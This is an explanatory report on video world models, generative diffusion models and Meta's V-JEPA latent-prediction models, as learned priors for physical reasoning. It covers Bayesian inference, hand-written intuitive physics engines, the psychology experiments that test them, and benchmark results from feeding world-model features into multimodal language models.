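# Video World Models as Priors for Physical Reasoning from Images and Video

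## What a video world model is and how it learns

A video world model is a neural network trained to predict hidden parts of a video, either future frames or a region somewhere in the clip. The training needs no human labels because the hidden footage supplies the correct answer. Film and advertising studios use these models to make video, and robotics groups use them to rehearse actions. The models are also relevant to physical reasoning, an older problem in artificial intelligence that involves inferring something a picture or short clip does not show. Generative video models, the more familiar type, produce frames that a person can watch, while latent-prediction models produce only an internal numerical description of the missing video.

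A viewer who sees a glass sliding towards the edge of a table expects it to tip, fall, and reach the floor in less than half a second. The viewer also expects that it will probably smash on tile, that it may survive on carpet, and that it still exists if the tabletop hides it on the way down. None of this is in the image. Dai Qionghai, who heads the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, used almost the same example in the Chinese newspaper article *世界模型* ("World Models", 科技日报, 2026). People foresee the path of a cup sliding off a table, see the danger, and step in, and Dai called this the hardest ability for AI to learn.

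Psychologists call such everyday expectations about objects intuitive physics. People expect objects to persist when hidden, not to pass through each other, and to fall when nothing holds them up. Physical inference uses these expectations to reason from what is visible in a scene to its hidden causes, hidden properties or future events. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers a pool below the edge of the picture, expects a splash within a second or two, and sees that the same dive with no water below would end in disaster.

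### From Craik's small-scale models to neural networks

In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and runs it to try out events before they happen. Control engineers later gave the idea a mathematical form, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out in two equations. The engineer hand-picks a few variables *x* that describe the system, such as the height and speed of the falling glass. One equation, *ẋ = f(x, u)*, gives how fast those variables change under a control input *u*. The other, *y = g(x)*, gives what a sensor would record. The method is precise when somebody knows the right variables and laws, but nobody can list them for a whole kitchen.

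Neural networks offered a way to learn both from data. According to *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a controller an extra module, the "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the design in 2018 in a paper also titled "World Models", which Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with one of the company's researchers, credits with popularizing the term. Ha and Schmidhuber worked with video games, including a car-racing game. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, a second predicted how the list would change after a given action, and a small controller used both to choose what to do. They also showed that a program could train entirely inside the simulation that the networks generated.

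Ha and Schmidhuber's networks learned from play, with a record of every action, whereas most video models, as Wang and colleagues point out, learn by passively observing huge numbers of clips, with no actions and no goal. Video models also usually lack a compact *x*. They treat the footage so far as the state of the scene and predict the next observation from it. This approach is easy to scale up but awkward over long stretches, because the model has to keep a great deal of past video in memory or lose track of what it showed.

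Oh notes that some researchers reserve "world model" for an explicit model of dynamics that can be run forward, while others use it for any network whose internal representations capture predictive regularities. This report uses the term for both, provided the network was trained to predict missing or future parts of video.

### Generative video models

Most current generative video models are diffusion models, and building one takes roughly three steps.

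Raw video is far too large to model directly, so developers first train an autoencoder to compress it. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns a clip into a much smaller block of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the clip from that block. The set of possible blocks is the model's latent space. A patch of video 8 pixels high, 8 wide and 4 frames long holds 768 colour values, and a typical compressor stores it as about 16 numbers. Those numbers must keep enough detail for the decoder to redraw the picture.

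Next comes training on noise. Call the compressed clip *z₀*. The training program draws a random noise level *t* and a block of random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes them:

*zₜ = aₜ z₀ + bₜ ε*

As *t* rises, the weight *aₜ* falls from 1 towards 0 and *bₜ* rises from 0 towards 1, so *zₜ* goes from the clean clip to pure static. The network receives *zₜ* and *t* and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise *ε*. (Some recent systems predict a mixture of noise and clip, which is nearly equivalent.) At low noise, the task is to clean up texture. At high noise, almost nothing of the clip survives, so the network can reduce its error only by relying on what clips usually look like, such as where floors are and which way loose objects move. Under squared error, the best estimate of the clean clip is the average of all the clean clips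 that could have produced the noisy one. If half of them show the glass breaking and half show it bouncing, the best estimate at high noise is a blur of the two.

To generate a video, the program starts from pure static, runs the network to get its estimate, removes a little of the noise, and repeats, commonly for dozens of steps. As the noise falls, the estimate sharpens from a blur into one outcome. The decoder then turns the finished block into frames. Different starting static can lead to a different video, so the model represents a range of possible futures and produces one sample at a time. A future generated from a starting image or clip is called a rollout. Oh uses "rollout" only for sequences that a model generates and "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment.

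The last step is conditioning, which ties the sample to a particular scene. To condition on text, the builders train on captioned clips and feed the caption to the network alongside the noisy block. To condition on a first frame, they supply that frame without noise and leave the rest as noise for the network to fill in. Given a photograph of the glass at the table's edge, the model then produces footage that begins there. The more conditioning the model receives, the less it has to make up. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), an announcement from a company that builds 3D world models, gives an example in which its model drew an aerial view of a property from ground-level photographs. With one photograph, of the garden, the model reproduced the garden and made up everything around it. With a second photograph it also got the cottage next door right, and with a third, of the main house, it got the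 whole scene right.

Text is a more troublesome condition for studying physics. Most systems strengthen the caption's influence by running the network with and without it and pushing the result further in the direction of the difference. Wang and colleagues observe that when an apple then falls in the video, it is unclear whether the scene's dynamics or the prompt made it fall. They raise a related concern about the order of events. Many of these models denoise all the frames of a clip at once and let each frame influence the others. Later frames therefore help shape earlier ones, whereas in the real world a glass shattering has no effect on how it slid beforehand.

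Models that generate frame by frame avoid this, but *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's page about its Genie 3 model, explains that they make it harder to keep a world consistent than generating a whole video at once does, because inaccuracies build up the longer the model runs. Genie 3 generates 20 to 24 frames a second, stays largely consistent for several minutes, and recalls particular changes for up to a minute.

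### Latent-prediction models

The best-known latent-prediction models are Meta's V-JEPA series, short for "video joint-embedding predictive architecture". The name comes from a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who reasoned that much of what a video contains is both unpredictable and unimportant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A model that must reproduce pixels spends effort on the leaves, while one that predicts a description of the scene can leave them out and keep the path of a moving object.

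*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first V-JEPA was trained. Each training clip has 16 frames and covers about three seconds. The program divides the clip into tokens, which are blocks of 16 by 16 pixels across two frames, and hides about 90% of them. At the standard resolution, a clip has 1,568 tokens. The hidden regions are large and stay in the same place throughout the clip, because the model could easily fill in a briefly hidden patch by copying from the previous frame.

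Three networks take part. The encoder reads the visible tokens and produces a list of numbers, a representation, for each. The predictor, a smaller network, receives those representations plus markers giving the positions of the hidden tokens, and outputs a guess at the representation of each hidden token. The target encoder reads the complete clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have guessed. The training loss is the L1 distance between guess and target, the sum of the absolute differences:

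*loss = ‖ P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y) ‖₁*

Here *x* is the visible part of the clip, *y* the hidden part, *Δ* the positions of the hidden tokens, *E* the encoder, *P* the predictor and *Ē* the target encoder. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the target is (0.5, 1.0, 0.0), the loss is 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

If the encoder gave the same output for every video, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To guard against it, V-JEPA changes the target encoder only slowly and never trains it directly. Instead, after each training step, the target encoder's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the encoder's new weights, so the encoder always trains against a lagging copy of itself.

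Why this works is not fully settled. Bardes and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which each representation is a single number. Under an L1 loss, the best prediction is the median of the target given what is visible. If the predictor outputs that median, the encoder can lower the loss further only by capturing more information about the video, which narrows the spread around the median. They conjecture that the slow target keeps the predictor close enough to optimal for the argument to hold. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, consider the theory incomplete because the procedure does not in general minimize any well-defined quantity. They drop the slow copy and add a penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output cannot match. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few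 hours, though it uses recorded actions as well as frames.

Bardes and colleagues compared predicting representations with predicting pixels by training two otherwise matched models on the same 2 million videos and testing each with its weights frozen. The model that predicted representations was more accurate on Kinetics-400 (73.7% to 68.6%), a set of human actions that a model can often recognize from the objects in view. On Something-Something v2, where the classes depend on motion, the two models were nearly equal (66.2% to 66.0%). Both models learned by filling in hidden patches, so the comparison is weak evidence about diffusion models.

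Scores like these come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's internal representation to see what information it holds. Because the network cannot change, a good score is evidence that the information was already there, although a larger probe can learn part of the task itself. Assran and colleagues used a four-layer probe to measure V-JEPA 2. They raised the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, enlarged the encoder from 300 million to over a billion parameters, and trained for longer and at higher resolution. Together these changes raised average accuracy across six tasks by 4.0 points, of which the additional video accounted for one point. They also connected the encoder to a language model to make a multimodal language model, which takes images or video along with text and answers in text.

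V-JEPA learns by filling in masked regions of video frames. Part of every frame stays visible, so the model never trains on pure forecasting. The appendix of *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes a simple way to adapt the task to forecasting. The encoder receives the opening frames, the predictor estimates the representation of the rest, and the same formula then gives the error in predicting the future. Researchers use this error as a measure of surprise.

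### The leading systems in December 2026

Most of the prominent recent releases belong to the generative family. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in late October 2026, builds worlds that a user can explore in real time and is Google's first such model to generate sound, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds*. It rolled out to subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan on 18 November, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Nvidia's Cosmos 3 is a set of open models that generate video responding to actions, for work on robots and self-driving cars (gen-ai.news, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, 2026). PAN 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, combines a language model that plans actions with a 29-billion-parameter diffusion model that shows their results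 in clips of up to 20 seconds (gen-ai.news, *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model*, 2026). World Labs' Atlas, introduced on 1 September, is also a diffusion model and generates up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user sets. In the latent-prediction family, the latest V-JEPA model, V-JEPA 2.1, is trained to predict visible as well as hidden tokens, at several layers of the encoder. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) credits this change with better spatial detail but finds that models of this kind still represent 3D geometry less well than networks that learn to give matching outputs for altered views of the same image. H-JEPA, from LeCun's new company Advanced Machine Intelligence and several universities, stacks latent predictors so that each level looks further ahead than the one below. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, report that three levels raised success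 in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, and that the upper levels kept the walking robot's position but lost the pose of its legs. H-JEPA learns from recorded actions, mostly in simulation, so it is closer to Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing networks than to a model trained only on video.

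## What it means for a world model to be a prior

Physical inference needs more information than images and video contain, because many different scenes produce the same pixels. A marble near the camera and a bowling ball far away can appear as the same disc. A hollow steel ball looks like a solid one. A photograph of a half-open door doesn't show whether the door is opening, closing or still. Video shows which way the door is moving, but video of the two steel balls falling would barely distinguish them, because they fall at almost the same rate. Telling them apart would require seeing them collide with something or roll down a slope.

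The future is uncertain in the same way, as with the glass at the table's edge. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of simulated scenes that look identical for half a second, then diverge because their collisions follow different rules.

Under the strict definition in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026), a conclusion follows from a set of images if it holds in every complete world compatible with them. By that standard, footage of a ball rolling behind a screen does not establish that the ball still exists. Viewers believe the ball still exists because they consider some of the compatible worlds far more likely than others. A prior is how likely they considered each world before they saw the footage.

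### Bayes' rule and the ball behind the screen

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a prior with evidence:

*P(h | o) = P(o | h) · P(h) / P(o)*

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the hidden state of the scene and *o* is the observation. *P(h)* is the prior. The likelihood, *P(o | h)*, is the probability of seeing *o* if *h* is true. *P(o)* is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The posterior, *P(h | o)*, is the probability of *h* given *o*.

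Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen fast enough to come out the other side in about a second, but after two seconds it has not reappeared. One explanation is that it hit a hidden obstacle. Another is that the path is clear and the ball slowed down, as rolling balls do, though seldom by this much. The last is that it vanished. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of no ball after two seconds | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if all priors were equal |
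|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Slowing down | 0.899 | 0.05 | 0.0450 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Vanishing | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 0.007 | 0.51 |

The hypothesis that the ball vanished fits the evidence perfectly, because a ball that no longer exists never comes out. A reasoner who gave every hypothesis the same prior would conclude that the ball had probably vanished, and only the low prior on vanishing prevents that conclusion.

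Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Suppose someone lifts the screen and the viewer sees neither a ball nor an obstacle, and would overlook them only one time in ten thousand. With the posteriors in the table as the new priors, the probability of vanishing rises from 0.007 to about 0.99. If the viewer's original prior for vanishing had been exactly zero, no evidence could have changed it.

The likelihoods also rest on background knowledge. Nobody could put 0.05 on a slow ball without knowing how balls roll. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write the rule for physical scenes in a form that brings this out:

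*p(l | oₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | l, o₀, Φ) · p(o₀ | l) · p(l)*

Here *l* is a hidden property such as an object's mass, *o₀* is what is visible at the start, *oₜ* is what is visible later, and *Φ* is the reasoner's knowledge of how scenes unfold. Each factor includes background expectations. *p(l)* describes how common heavy objects are, *p(o₀ | l)* describes how heavy objects look, and *Φ* describes what a heavy object does when something hits it. People expect a block that looks like wood to be lighter than one that looks like iron, but they quickly revise their estimate of the weights if they see the wooden-looking block send the iron-looking one flying.

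Statisticians reserve "prior" for *p(l)*. People who call a video world model a prior usually mean the wider set of expectations, above all *Φ*. Oh describes a related usage among engineers who build world models that advance one step at a time, in which the prior is the model's estimate of the next state before the next frame arrives and the posterior is its estimate afterwards. For predicting what happens next, *Φ* supplies the prior directly.

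### A simulator written by hand

Before networks could learn *Φ* from video, researchers wrote it by hand. The best-known attempt is the "intuitive physics engine" of Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013). *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* proposes that people judge physical scenes by running something like a noisy version of a video game's physics software.

The model starts from a three-dimensional description of the scene. It moves each object by a small random amount to represent a viewer's imprecise eyesight, and adds a small random push to represent a breeze or a knock. It then runs an ordinary physics engine forward and records the result. It repeats this many times with new random numbers. Its answer to "Will this tower fall?" is the average share of blocks that fell across these runs.

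In the main experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall, and they were correct roughly 66% of the time. The model's answers correlated with their average ratings at 0.92. Its noise was tuned to fit the ratings, with position errors of about a fifth of a block's shorter side and pushes on the scale of a light tap. Without noise, the engine computed what each tower would actually do, and the correlation fell to 0.64. One delicately balanced tower stood, yet people rated it among the most unstable. The noisy model made the same mistake because almost any slightly different tower would have collapsed.

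Battaglia and colleagues then tested the model on other tasks with the same noise settings. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average direction was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, as shown by their colour, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored weight. In the hardest task, people imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The correlation was 0.89 when they did not know the direction of the bump and 0.86 when an arrow showed it. Formulas based on visible features such as a tower's height matched people's judgments less well in every task. Each group had only 10 to 13 people, but using the same noise settings across tasks makes it less likely that the fit is due to tuning.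 The variation in people's answers suggested that they based each judgment on only about three to seven simulated runs.

The same machinery can be used to infer causes from effects. When two blocks collide on a screen, people identify the heavier one more reliably if the collision is bouncy. Newton's laws give the ratio of the masses from the velocities before and after, however bouncy the collision, so earlier psychologists took the bias as a sign that people use the wrong physics. Smith and colleagues describe a different explanation. Less bouncy collisions leave the blocks moving more slowly, and slow speeds are harder to tell apart. A reasoner with correct physics, imperfect eyesight and a prior expectation that things move slowly shows the same bias.

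For more complicated scenes, a program can guess the hidden masses, run the engine, compare the result with the video and adjust the guess, typically repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim et al., 2015) applied this method to real videos, using a 3D physics engine as *Φ*, and inferred properties such as mass and friction from relatively short searches.

### Errors that a simulator should not make

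Critics reply that people get simple physical questions wrong in ways that no simulation would. *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2019) reports three experiments that tested this.

A simulator has to keep track of every block to predict reliably how a tower will fall. To test whether people do this, researchers showed 100 people an unstable ten-block tower beside four pictures of collapsed heaps, and asked which heap the tower would leave. Three of the heaps were impossible because blocks were missing, extra, or the wrong colour or shape. People chose correctly on 6.3 of 14 questions on average, where guessing would give 3.5. They were right 59% of the time when each impossible heap lacked one block, and only 69% when each lacked three.

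A simulator also has to keep events in order. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of clips in which, for example, two marbles ran down separate ramps, and predicted which would reach the ground first. They averaged 4.8 correct answers out of 12, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers designed the scenes to mislead, but they argue that a simulator advancing both marbles together should still get the order right.

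The last experiment tested probability judgments. A cannonball flies towards a falling pink sphere, and the clip stops before they can meet. People rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and separately how likely the cannonball was to hit it and the sphere then to end up on the grass. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, but people rated it 7.3 percentage points higher on average, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Anyone counting outcomes over a set of complete simulations would avoid this error, because every run in which both things happen is also a run in which the sphere lands on the grass.

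Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, answered this last result. They suggest that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant, and that a question about the sphere alone sometimes leads them to leave the cannonball out. If *s* is the probability that they include it, their estimate for the grass is:

*p(grass) = s · [p(hit) · p(grass | hit) + (1 − p(hit)) · p(grass | no hit)] + (1 − s) · p(grass | no hit)*

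Suppose a sphere starts over a hole in the grass, with made-up probabilities of 0.8 for a hit, 0.7 for grass after a hit and 0.05 for grass without one. The probability of a hit followed by grass is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A full simulation gives 0.57 for grass, which is consistent because it is at least 0.56. With *s* = 0.87, the estimate for grass drops to about 0.50, below the probability of the combined event, so the fallacy appears.

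The value 0.87 best fitted the answers of 60 new participants to 15 versions of the scene. With that single parameter, the model's predicted gap between the two ratings correlated with the real gap at 0.91. The model also explained why the fallacy appeared in some scenes and not others, although people committed it at two starting positions where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues did not test the missing blocks or the misordered marbles, so those results still count against the simulation account.

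A wider dispute is about how much people rely on simulation in physical reasoning. People do very badly when asked to draw the path of a swinging pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but much better when asked to place a bucket to catch it. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, conclude from such differences that people rely on many task-specific methods, with simulation at most a small part. Smith and colleagues conclude that people draw the diagram using a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning instead of the simulator. Both sides accept some mixture of simulation and other methods. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, propose that people use a simple rule whenever the effort it saves outweighs the loss of accuracy. *A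 simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also combines simulation with mental shortcuts.

Davis and colleagues also object that no physics engine works for everything, and this objection matters more for machines. An ordinary household has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, from kitchen knives and graters to scissors and a lawn mower, and a programmer would have to find a suitable model of how each one cuts its material. Even a few seconds of realistic simulated disaster in a film can take experts several days. Ordinary video already shows all of these tools in use, which is the practical case for learning *Φ* from video. A learned *Φ* need not resemble an engine inside, however. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2, a network that fills in missing pixels. An engine stores an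 object's velocity once and uses it for every question. In these networks, the direction of motion was spread over dozens of dimensions and barely overlapped with the information that separated possible clips from impossible ones.

### What a learned prior is not

A learned prior differs from an architectural bias, which is a tendency a network has before it sees any data. Generating a clip frame by frame rather than all at once creates one such bias, but neither design contains any information about glass. Smith and colleagues' equation extends naturally to cover this distinction. If the reasoner does not yet know the dynamics, it must also infer *Φ*, starting from a prior over possible dynamics. The architecture and training procedure act as that higher-level prior by making some dynamics easier to learn than others. Training then produces one version of *Φ*, which becomes the prior for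 the next clip. Researchers disagree about how much must be built in at the start, for infants as well as for machines.

A learned prior is also more than a tally of what the training videos showed. A tally can be enough for simple problems. Smith and colleagues report that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions matches people's ability to say which of two objects is heavier. But *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* estimates that ten blocks can form at least 1.14 × 10⁵⁰ configurations. Almost any tower is therefore new, and a useful prior has to give sensible expectations for arrangements that no video contains. Events can also occur more or less often in video than in life. People often film towers that fall and rarely film those that stay standing, so a model that faithfully copied its training clips could expect too many collapses.

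A physical law also differs from a prior. Gravity and friction determine what a given tower will do, but not how often people build towers like it or how accurately a viewer can see them. Battaglia and colleagues' balanced tower stands under the laws of mechanics, but a reasonable prior predicts that it will fall, because most towers that look like it do. Laws also have no exceptions, while a prior is a matter of degree and should give way to enough evidence. A model that has learned only that objects usually fall should be able to change its prediction when shown a helium balloon.

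### Why a latent-prediction model is only loosely a prior

A generative video model provides the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires indirectly, because each rollout is a sample from its distribution of futures. If a glass breaks in 70 of 100 rollouts, the model assigns breaking a probability of about 0.7. If the model is also given a caption, that estimate depends on the caption as well as the scene. A latent-prediction model such as V-JEPA 2 instead predicts a single representation, and its error can be computed once the real footage is available.

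The error becomes a probability only under an added assumption. Suppose that each of the *d* numbers in the true representation *z* scatters around the guess *ẑ* in a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak whose sides fall away exponentially, with width *b*. Then:

*−log p(z | ẑ) = ‖z − ẑ‖₁ / b + d · log(2b)*

If *b* is the same for every clip, the last term is a constant, and a smaller L1 error always means a higher probability. *VJEPA* (2026), a probabilistic design distinct from Meta's V-JEPA, includes the parallel derivation for squared error, which assumes a Gaussian with fixed variance.

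But some scenes are much harder to predict than others, so a fixed width is unrealistic. Suppose the appropriate width is 0.1 for a ball rolling across a smooth floor and 1 for a tumbling die, and that each prediction is off by 0.5 on one number. The formula gives about 3.4 for the ball and 1.2 for the die, which makes the miss on the ball about nine times less probable, even though the raw errors are equal.

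A single prediction also works badly when more than one outcome is possible. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 if the glass breaks and −1 if it bounces, and both are equally likely. Under the L1 loss, no guess does better than 0. If the model predicts 0, both possible outcomes have an error of 1, while a nonsensical outcome halfway between breaking and bouncing has an error of 0 and is rated the most probable.

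Even the units of the error are arbitrary. *Social-JEPA* (2026) proves that, for a model with perfect predictions, one can stretch or mix the axes of its representation by any invertible linear map, adjust the predictor to match, and keep the loss at zero. With small errors, the loss stays nearly the same. An error of 0.4 in one model therefore can't be compared with 0.4 in another. Comparing two almost identical clips within one model is safer, since the scale is the same and the appropriate width should be similar.

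Any probability obtained this way applies to the representation, and many different videos can share one representation. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) explains that standard training of these models matches representations and does not necessarily make the observed frames more probable. Researchers can build a stricter prior by changing the design. *VJEPA* learns the spread of the prediction instead of fixing it. *Var-JEPA* (2026) replaces the encoders and predictor with probability distributions and adds reconstruction of the data, so the predictor becomes a learned conditional prior in the statistical sense. V-JEPA 2 has neither change, so its error is best used as a rough way to rank clips by how expected they were.

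### Four ways to use the prior

Researchers draw on these models in four main ways, and only some of them involve an explicit probability.

| Use | What it takes from the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The encoder's internal representation of a clip, which a probe or a multimodal language model then uses to answer questions | The information may be hard to reach. Joseph and colleagues found that the signal separating possible from impossible clips peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. |
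| Plausibility score | Surprise, the gap between the predicted and the actual video, as a rough stand-in for low probability | A possible but unpredictable event may score worse than an impossible one in a simple scene. |
| Generated futures | Rollouts from a starting image or clip, as samples of what could happen next | The video may look convincing and break physical laws, the prompt may decide the outcome, or a few samples may miss a likely future. |
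| Prior over hidden properties | Expectations about mass, friction or the rules of a collision, for combining with evidence from the clip | The expectations may be so strong that the model follows the usual rule when the clip demonstrates another. |

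## Using a world model's internal features to answer questions about scenes

The most direct of the four uses gives a language model the numbers that a world model computes internally, without having the world model generate any video. A multimodal language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns a picture into tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch. A projector, a small network, converts those tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer from the converted tokens and the question.

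Most developers use an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which was trained to match images to captions. These encoders are good at identifying what a picture shows, but they process video one frame at a time and have learned little about motion. A video world model could plausibly supply the missing information about motion.

### One denoising step in Stable Video Diffusion

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Models Benefit VLMs for World Dynamics?*, tried this with Stable Video Diffusion, a generative video model that animates still images. ("VLM" is short for vision-language model, another name for a multimodal language model.) Their system, the Dynamic Vision Aligner or DyVA, works as follows:

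1. An autoencoder compresses the picture, and the program copies the result eight times to make a "video" in which nothing moves.
2. The diffusion network performs one denoising step, *Z₁ = Z₀ + Δσ · f(Z₀, σ₀, c)*. Here *Z₀* is the eight copies, *f* the network, *σ₀* the starting noise level, *Δσ* the size of the step and *c* the conditioning.
3. Instead of decoding *Z₁* into frames, the program records activations inside the network. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. DyVA takes the activations just before the middle stage, where the input is smallest.
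4. One projector converts these activations into tokens for the language model. Another converts the tokens that SigLIP produces from the original picture.
5. The language model receives both sets of tokens, joined end to end, along with the question.

The hope is that even one step makes the network estimate how a still scene would begin to move, so that its activations carry expectations about motion. Zhang and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the projectors and a seven-billion-parameter language model. Training used about 665,000 examples, none with more than one image, and took 165 GPU-hours. If a test question has several images, the program spreads them over the eight slots and fills the rest with copies of the first. Four images, for example, go into slots 1, 3, 6 and 8. SigLIP receives only the first image.

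DyVA's main result is on MindCube, which tests whether a model can work out the layout of a scene from a few views. Its best variant, which uses the language model Qwen2.5, scored 49.8%, against 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a 28.3% lead, which is the relative difference; the absolute gap is 11 percentage points. The best open competitor, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 47.4%, 2.4 points behind DyVA. A DyVA variant with the older Llama 2 scored 44.6%. The comparison includes no Qwen2.5 model with SigLIP alone, so it doesn't measure how much of the 49.8% came from the video features.

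Even DyVA's 2.4-point lead over LLaVA-OneVision on MindCube is doubtful. The benchmark has three kinds of question, and no single weighting of their listed scores gives both overall scores, 49.8% for DyVA and 47.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. A plain average gives 42.7% for DyVA and 43.0% for LLaVA-OneVision.

A cleaner comparison is between the Llama 2 variant and a model that has only SigLIP and was trained on the same 665,000 examples. The video features raised accuracy from 65.0% to 67.1% on VSR, a test of spatial relations in photographs. They lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 59.5% on a counting test, and by 2.8 and 1.1 points on two other spatial tests.

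Zhang and colleagues also replaced the usual image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, an open multimodal model, with the video features. The modified model scored below the original on every task. Given a picture of a lander and a rover on Mars, it described their positions correctly but called them rockets. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the compressed picture alone scored 47.0%, the diffusion network's activations 63.5%, and the activations plus SigLIP 75.4%. The network therefore adds a good deal to the compressed picture, but the system still needs an encoder trained on captions to identify objects reliably.

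Most of these tests measure spatial relations more than physical dynamics. MindCube mainly tests how a scene looks from another position, which requires no knowledge of what objects do when they collide or fall. DyVA did poorly on questions that depend on the order of events. Its best variant scored 62.1% on the action-sequence questions in SAT, another spatial test, against 84.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, whose training included video.

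### Successors built on newer video models

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Models Know Space*, took features from Wan2.1, an open text-to-video diffusion model. Their program compresses the real video, mixes it with 30% noise, and runs the network once with an empty prompt, so that no caption can influence the result. It reads the activations at the twentieth layer and combines them with ordinary image features:

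*F = (1 − g) · F_gen + g · F_sem*

*F_gen* is the token from the video model, *F_sem* is the token from the image encoder, and *g* is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small network sets for each token. The largest gains came on tasks that involve locating things. On ScanRefer, where a model must find the object that a sentence describes in a scanned room, accuracy at the stricter threshold rose from 51.7% to 56.2%. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about video, the average rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. With the video model's features alone, the ScanRefer score was 48.3%.

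A control experiment by Wu and colleagues weakens the explanation that these gains come from knowledge of physics. They replaced Wan2.1 with other networks and kept the rest of the system. DINOv3, which learned from still images, reached 54.2% on ScanRefer, and V-JEPA 2 reached 54.9%. An image generator's autoencoder, which only compresses pictures, reached 55.1%. Features that contain no expectations about movement therefore provided most of the improvement.

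*GenDSR* (Yang, Zhang and Li, 2026) tests something closer to dynamics. It adds Wan2.1 features to Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent multimodal model, and tests the combined system on DSR-Bench, whose questions are about how distance, direction, orientation and speed change during a video. Besides the activations themselves, the system uses the difference between consecutive time steps, *ΔZₜ = Zₜ − Zₜ₋₁*, which makes changes easier to pick out from the background.

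Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.7% on DSR-Bench before fine-tuning and 62.0% after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions. Adding the activations raised this to 65.8%, and adding the differences raised it to 67.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, with the video features contributing 5.2 points. The previous best system, which uses features from a 3D reconstruction network, scored 66.1%.

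The gains were uneven. Accuracy on one type of speed question rose from 63.5% to 84.3%. On the benchmark's two question types labeled "direction prediction", accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.3% for one and rose from 36.4% to 38.2% for the other. The features helped more with describing motion in the clip than with answering the questions closest to forecasting.

### V-JEPA 2 on video questions

V-JEPA 2 is a more natural replacement for the image encoder than a diffusion model is, because its developers designed it to produce representations for other networks to use. Assran and colleagues first compared it with three image encoders. They froze each encoder and connected it to the same language model, Qwen2-7B, which they trained on the same 18 million examples.

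V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven video tests, and the best image encoder, Meta's Perception Encoder, averaged 49.1%. The gap was widest on tests of timing and change. V-JEPA 2 scored 33.3% to Perception Encoder's 27.5% on TemporalBench, and 31.1% to 26.7% on MVP, which pairs nearly identical videos and gives credit only if the model answers correctly about both. On PerceptionTest, whose questions cover memory, abstraction, physics and semantics, V-JEPA 2 was slightly behind, at 72.0% to 72.3%. The controlled comparison is good evidence that V-JEPA 2 helps with temporal questions, but weaker evidence that it helps with physics.

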